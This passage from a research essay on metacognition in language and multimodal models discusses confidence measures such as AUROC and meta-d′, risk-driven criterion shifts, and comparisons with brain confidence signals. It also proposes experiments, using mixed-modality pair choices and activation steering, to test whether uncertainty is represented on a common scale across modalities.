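All the efficiencies are below 1, so the ratings lost some of the information behind the judgements. GPT-5's efficiency was nearly constant while its AUROC varied from 0.73 to 0.87, mostly because some tasks were easier for it than others. The two measures can also rank ratings differently. DeepSeek's ratings on the first task had a higher AUROC than Mistral's on the second, but a lower efficiency. Using AUROC to compare a model's confidence in pictures and sounds could therefore be misleading if the tasks differed in difficulty.

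Servajean and Servajean also tested whether the models became more cautious when the prompt described one of the two answers as high-risk. They measured the criterion, the point on the evidence scale where a model switches from one answer to the other. When GPT-5 judged speech and writing, its criterion was −0.13 standard deviations with no mention of risk. It moved to −1.21 when the prompt described one answer as high-risk and to 1.00 when it described the other that way. The other models usually shifted in the right direction, but by less and not in every task.

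The shift suggests that GPT-5 mainly changed its doubtful answers. If a model with a d′ of 2.3 and no bias switched half its risky answers at random, its d′ would fall to about 1.4. GPT-5's d′ changed by no more than 18% in that task, though it changed by up to 41% in the task with the deleted word. A criterion shift still doesn't require a higher-order estimate, because the model could apply a stricter threshold directly to the evidence. Servajean and Servajean do not claim that the models really monitor themselves.

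*Metacognition in LLMs*, a review by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), finds that metacognitive sensitivity and efficiency are generally weak to moderate. Larger models tend to do better, and longer reasoning can improve answers while making self-assessment worse. Liu and colleagues know of no work on whether one mechanism or several specialized ones produce these abilities. They cite an earlier version of Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) as early evidence that metacognitive efficiency differs between subject areas.

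Cacioli has since withdrawn the efficiency ratios in that study because the questions were open-ended, while d′ requires a choice between two alternatives. Without that choice, the calculation gives a ratio near 1 by construction. Cacioli replaced the ratios with the share of uncertainty about an answer's correctness that the model's confidence removes. On this measure, confidence was still least informative for science and technology in all four models. Confidence can therefore be more informative for some subjects than for others even when all the questions are text. A cross-modal study that uses meta-d′ needs two-choice questions.

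### A common path to the answer

Many multimodal models are language models that developers have extended to process images and sound, and they usually answer in text. A failure signal could therefore work across modalities just because every input goes through the same process for choosing words. The speech results are compatible with this, since the text-trained probe starts to work at about the layer where answers begin to form.

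Brains developed differently from models, in animals that evolved with several senses and often have to act before they have all the evidence. People can also use the speed of a decision as a cue to confidence, but a standard model runs the same number of layers for every token, so only the length of its written reasoning is comparable. A brain responds slightly differently each time it receives the same stimulus, whereas a model with fixed settings computes the same answer scores. Kumaran and colleagues had to imitate this noise by varying irrelevant details of their pictures.

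Brains may also have a common path to an answer, so this may be less of a difference from models than it seems. Some of the EEG markers of confidence that Faivre and colleagues found reflected preparation for movement, and rats receive the same drink for correct choices about smells and sounds. A shared route to action could make confidence look supramodal even if each sense represented its evidence separately. The analogy would then hold, but the signal that brains and models share would be about the decision, not the quality of the evidence.

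Researchers could test whether a probe detects only preparation for a reply by varying the form of the response. In a human experiment, people could respond to sights with a hand and to sounds with their voice. Similarly, a model that produces both text and speech tokens could answer questions about pictures in text and questions about recordings in speech. A probe that detected only preparation for a text reply should then fail on the recordings. Researchers could also study a model trained on all its modalities from the start. If probes transferred between modalities equally well in that model, the shared representation would not depend on adding pictures and sound to a finished language model.

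### Choosing between a sound and a picture

De Gardelle and colleagues' experiment could be adapted directly for an omni-modal model. The model would first answer two-choice questions about recordings and pictures, such as whether an instrument is a violin or a viola. Researchers would add noise or blur until the model answered 75% of the questions about recordings and 75% of those about pictures correctly. In a new conversation, the model would be given two of the questions with its answers and choose the answer that was more likely to be right. Some pairs would contain two recordings, some two pictures, and some one of each. Every pair would appear in both orders, because a model might favor whichever answer came first.

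Only pairs with one right and one wrong answer can show whether the model chooses well. At 75% accuracy, these make up 37.5% of all pairs. When both questions in such a pair have the same modality, the share of good choices is the AUROC of whatever the model uses to compare them. Suppose this AUROC is 0.76 for both recordings and pictures, and confidence in right and wrong answers follows Gaussian distributions. With a common scale, the model would also choose well in 76% of such pairs when they mix a recording with a picture. If its confidence in pictures were one standard deviation too high, this would fall to 71%, and the model would choose the picture in 74% of all mixed pairs, including those where both answers are right or both are wrong. With an offset of two standard deviations, the figures would be 61% and 90%.

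| Choices in same-modality pairs | Choices in mixed pairs | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Better than chance | Equally good, with no preference for a modality | The model can compare its confidence on a common scale. |
| Better than chance | Worse, with a strong preference for one modality | Confidence is informative in both modalities, but there is an offset between them. |
| Better than chance | Worse, with no clear preference | The scales have different spreads, or converting between them adds errors. |
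| Better than chance | No better than chance, with no clear preference | The model has no usable way to compare the modalities. |
| No better than chance | Any result | The model can't make such comparisons, so the test doesn't show whether it has a shared signal. |

Like people, the model might pass the test by judging whether each answer was easy for its modality. In a new conversation it would have no earlier trials to compare with, but training could give it a sense of what is typical. For both people and models, making the questions harder in one modality than in the other would reveal this strategy.

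The model might also rely on general beliefs about which tasks are hard. When Kim and Moon asked models which of two kinds of visual task they would do better on, only 42% of the choices were correct, which is worse than guessing. Predictions based on other models' average accuracy identified the harder task 94% of the time. In the proposed test, the model would judge particular answers it had already given, but researchers should still show the same pairs and answers to a second model. If the second model chose equally well, the first could have succeeded without information about its own state.

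A model might also choose poorly because it has trouble reporting its confidence. Kim and Moon found that models' answer probabilities on only five questions of each kind were a better guide to each model's particular weaknesses than the model's own predictions. Researchers should therefore check whether answer probabilities identify the right answer in the mixed pairs even when the model's choices don't.

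Choosing well between its answers about a picture and a recording would suggest that the model has a common scale for uncertainty, but not necessarily a common code, because it could convert two separate signals into words such as "fairly sure" and compare those. Steering could test for a common code. Researchers would use typed questions to find a direction in the model's activations associated with likely failure, then add it only at the line break after the answer about the recording. If the choice depends on a signal shared with text, the model should choose the picture more often, while a random vector of the same length should have little effect. Adding the direction after the answer about the picture instead should shift choices toward the recording by a similar amount.
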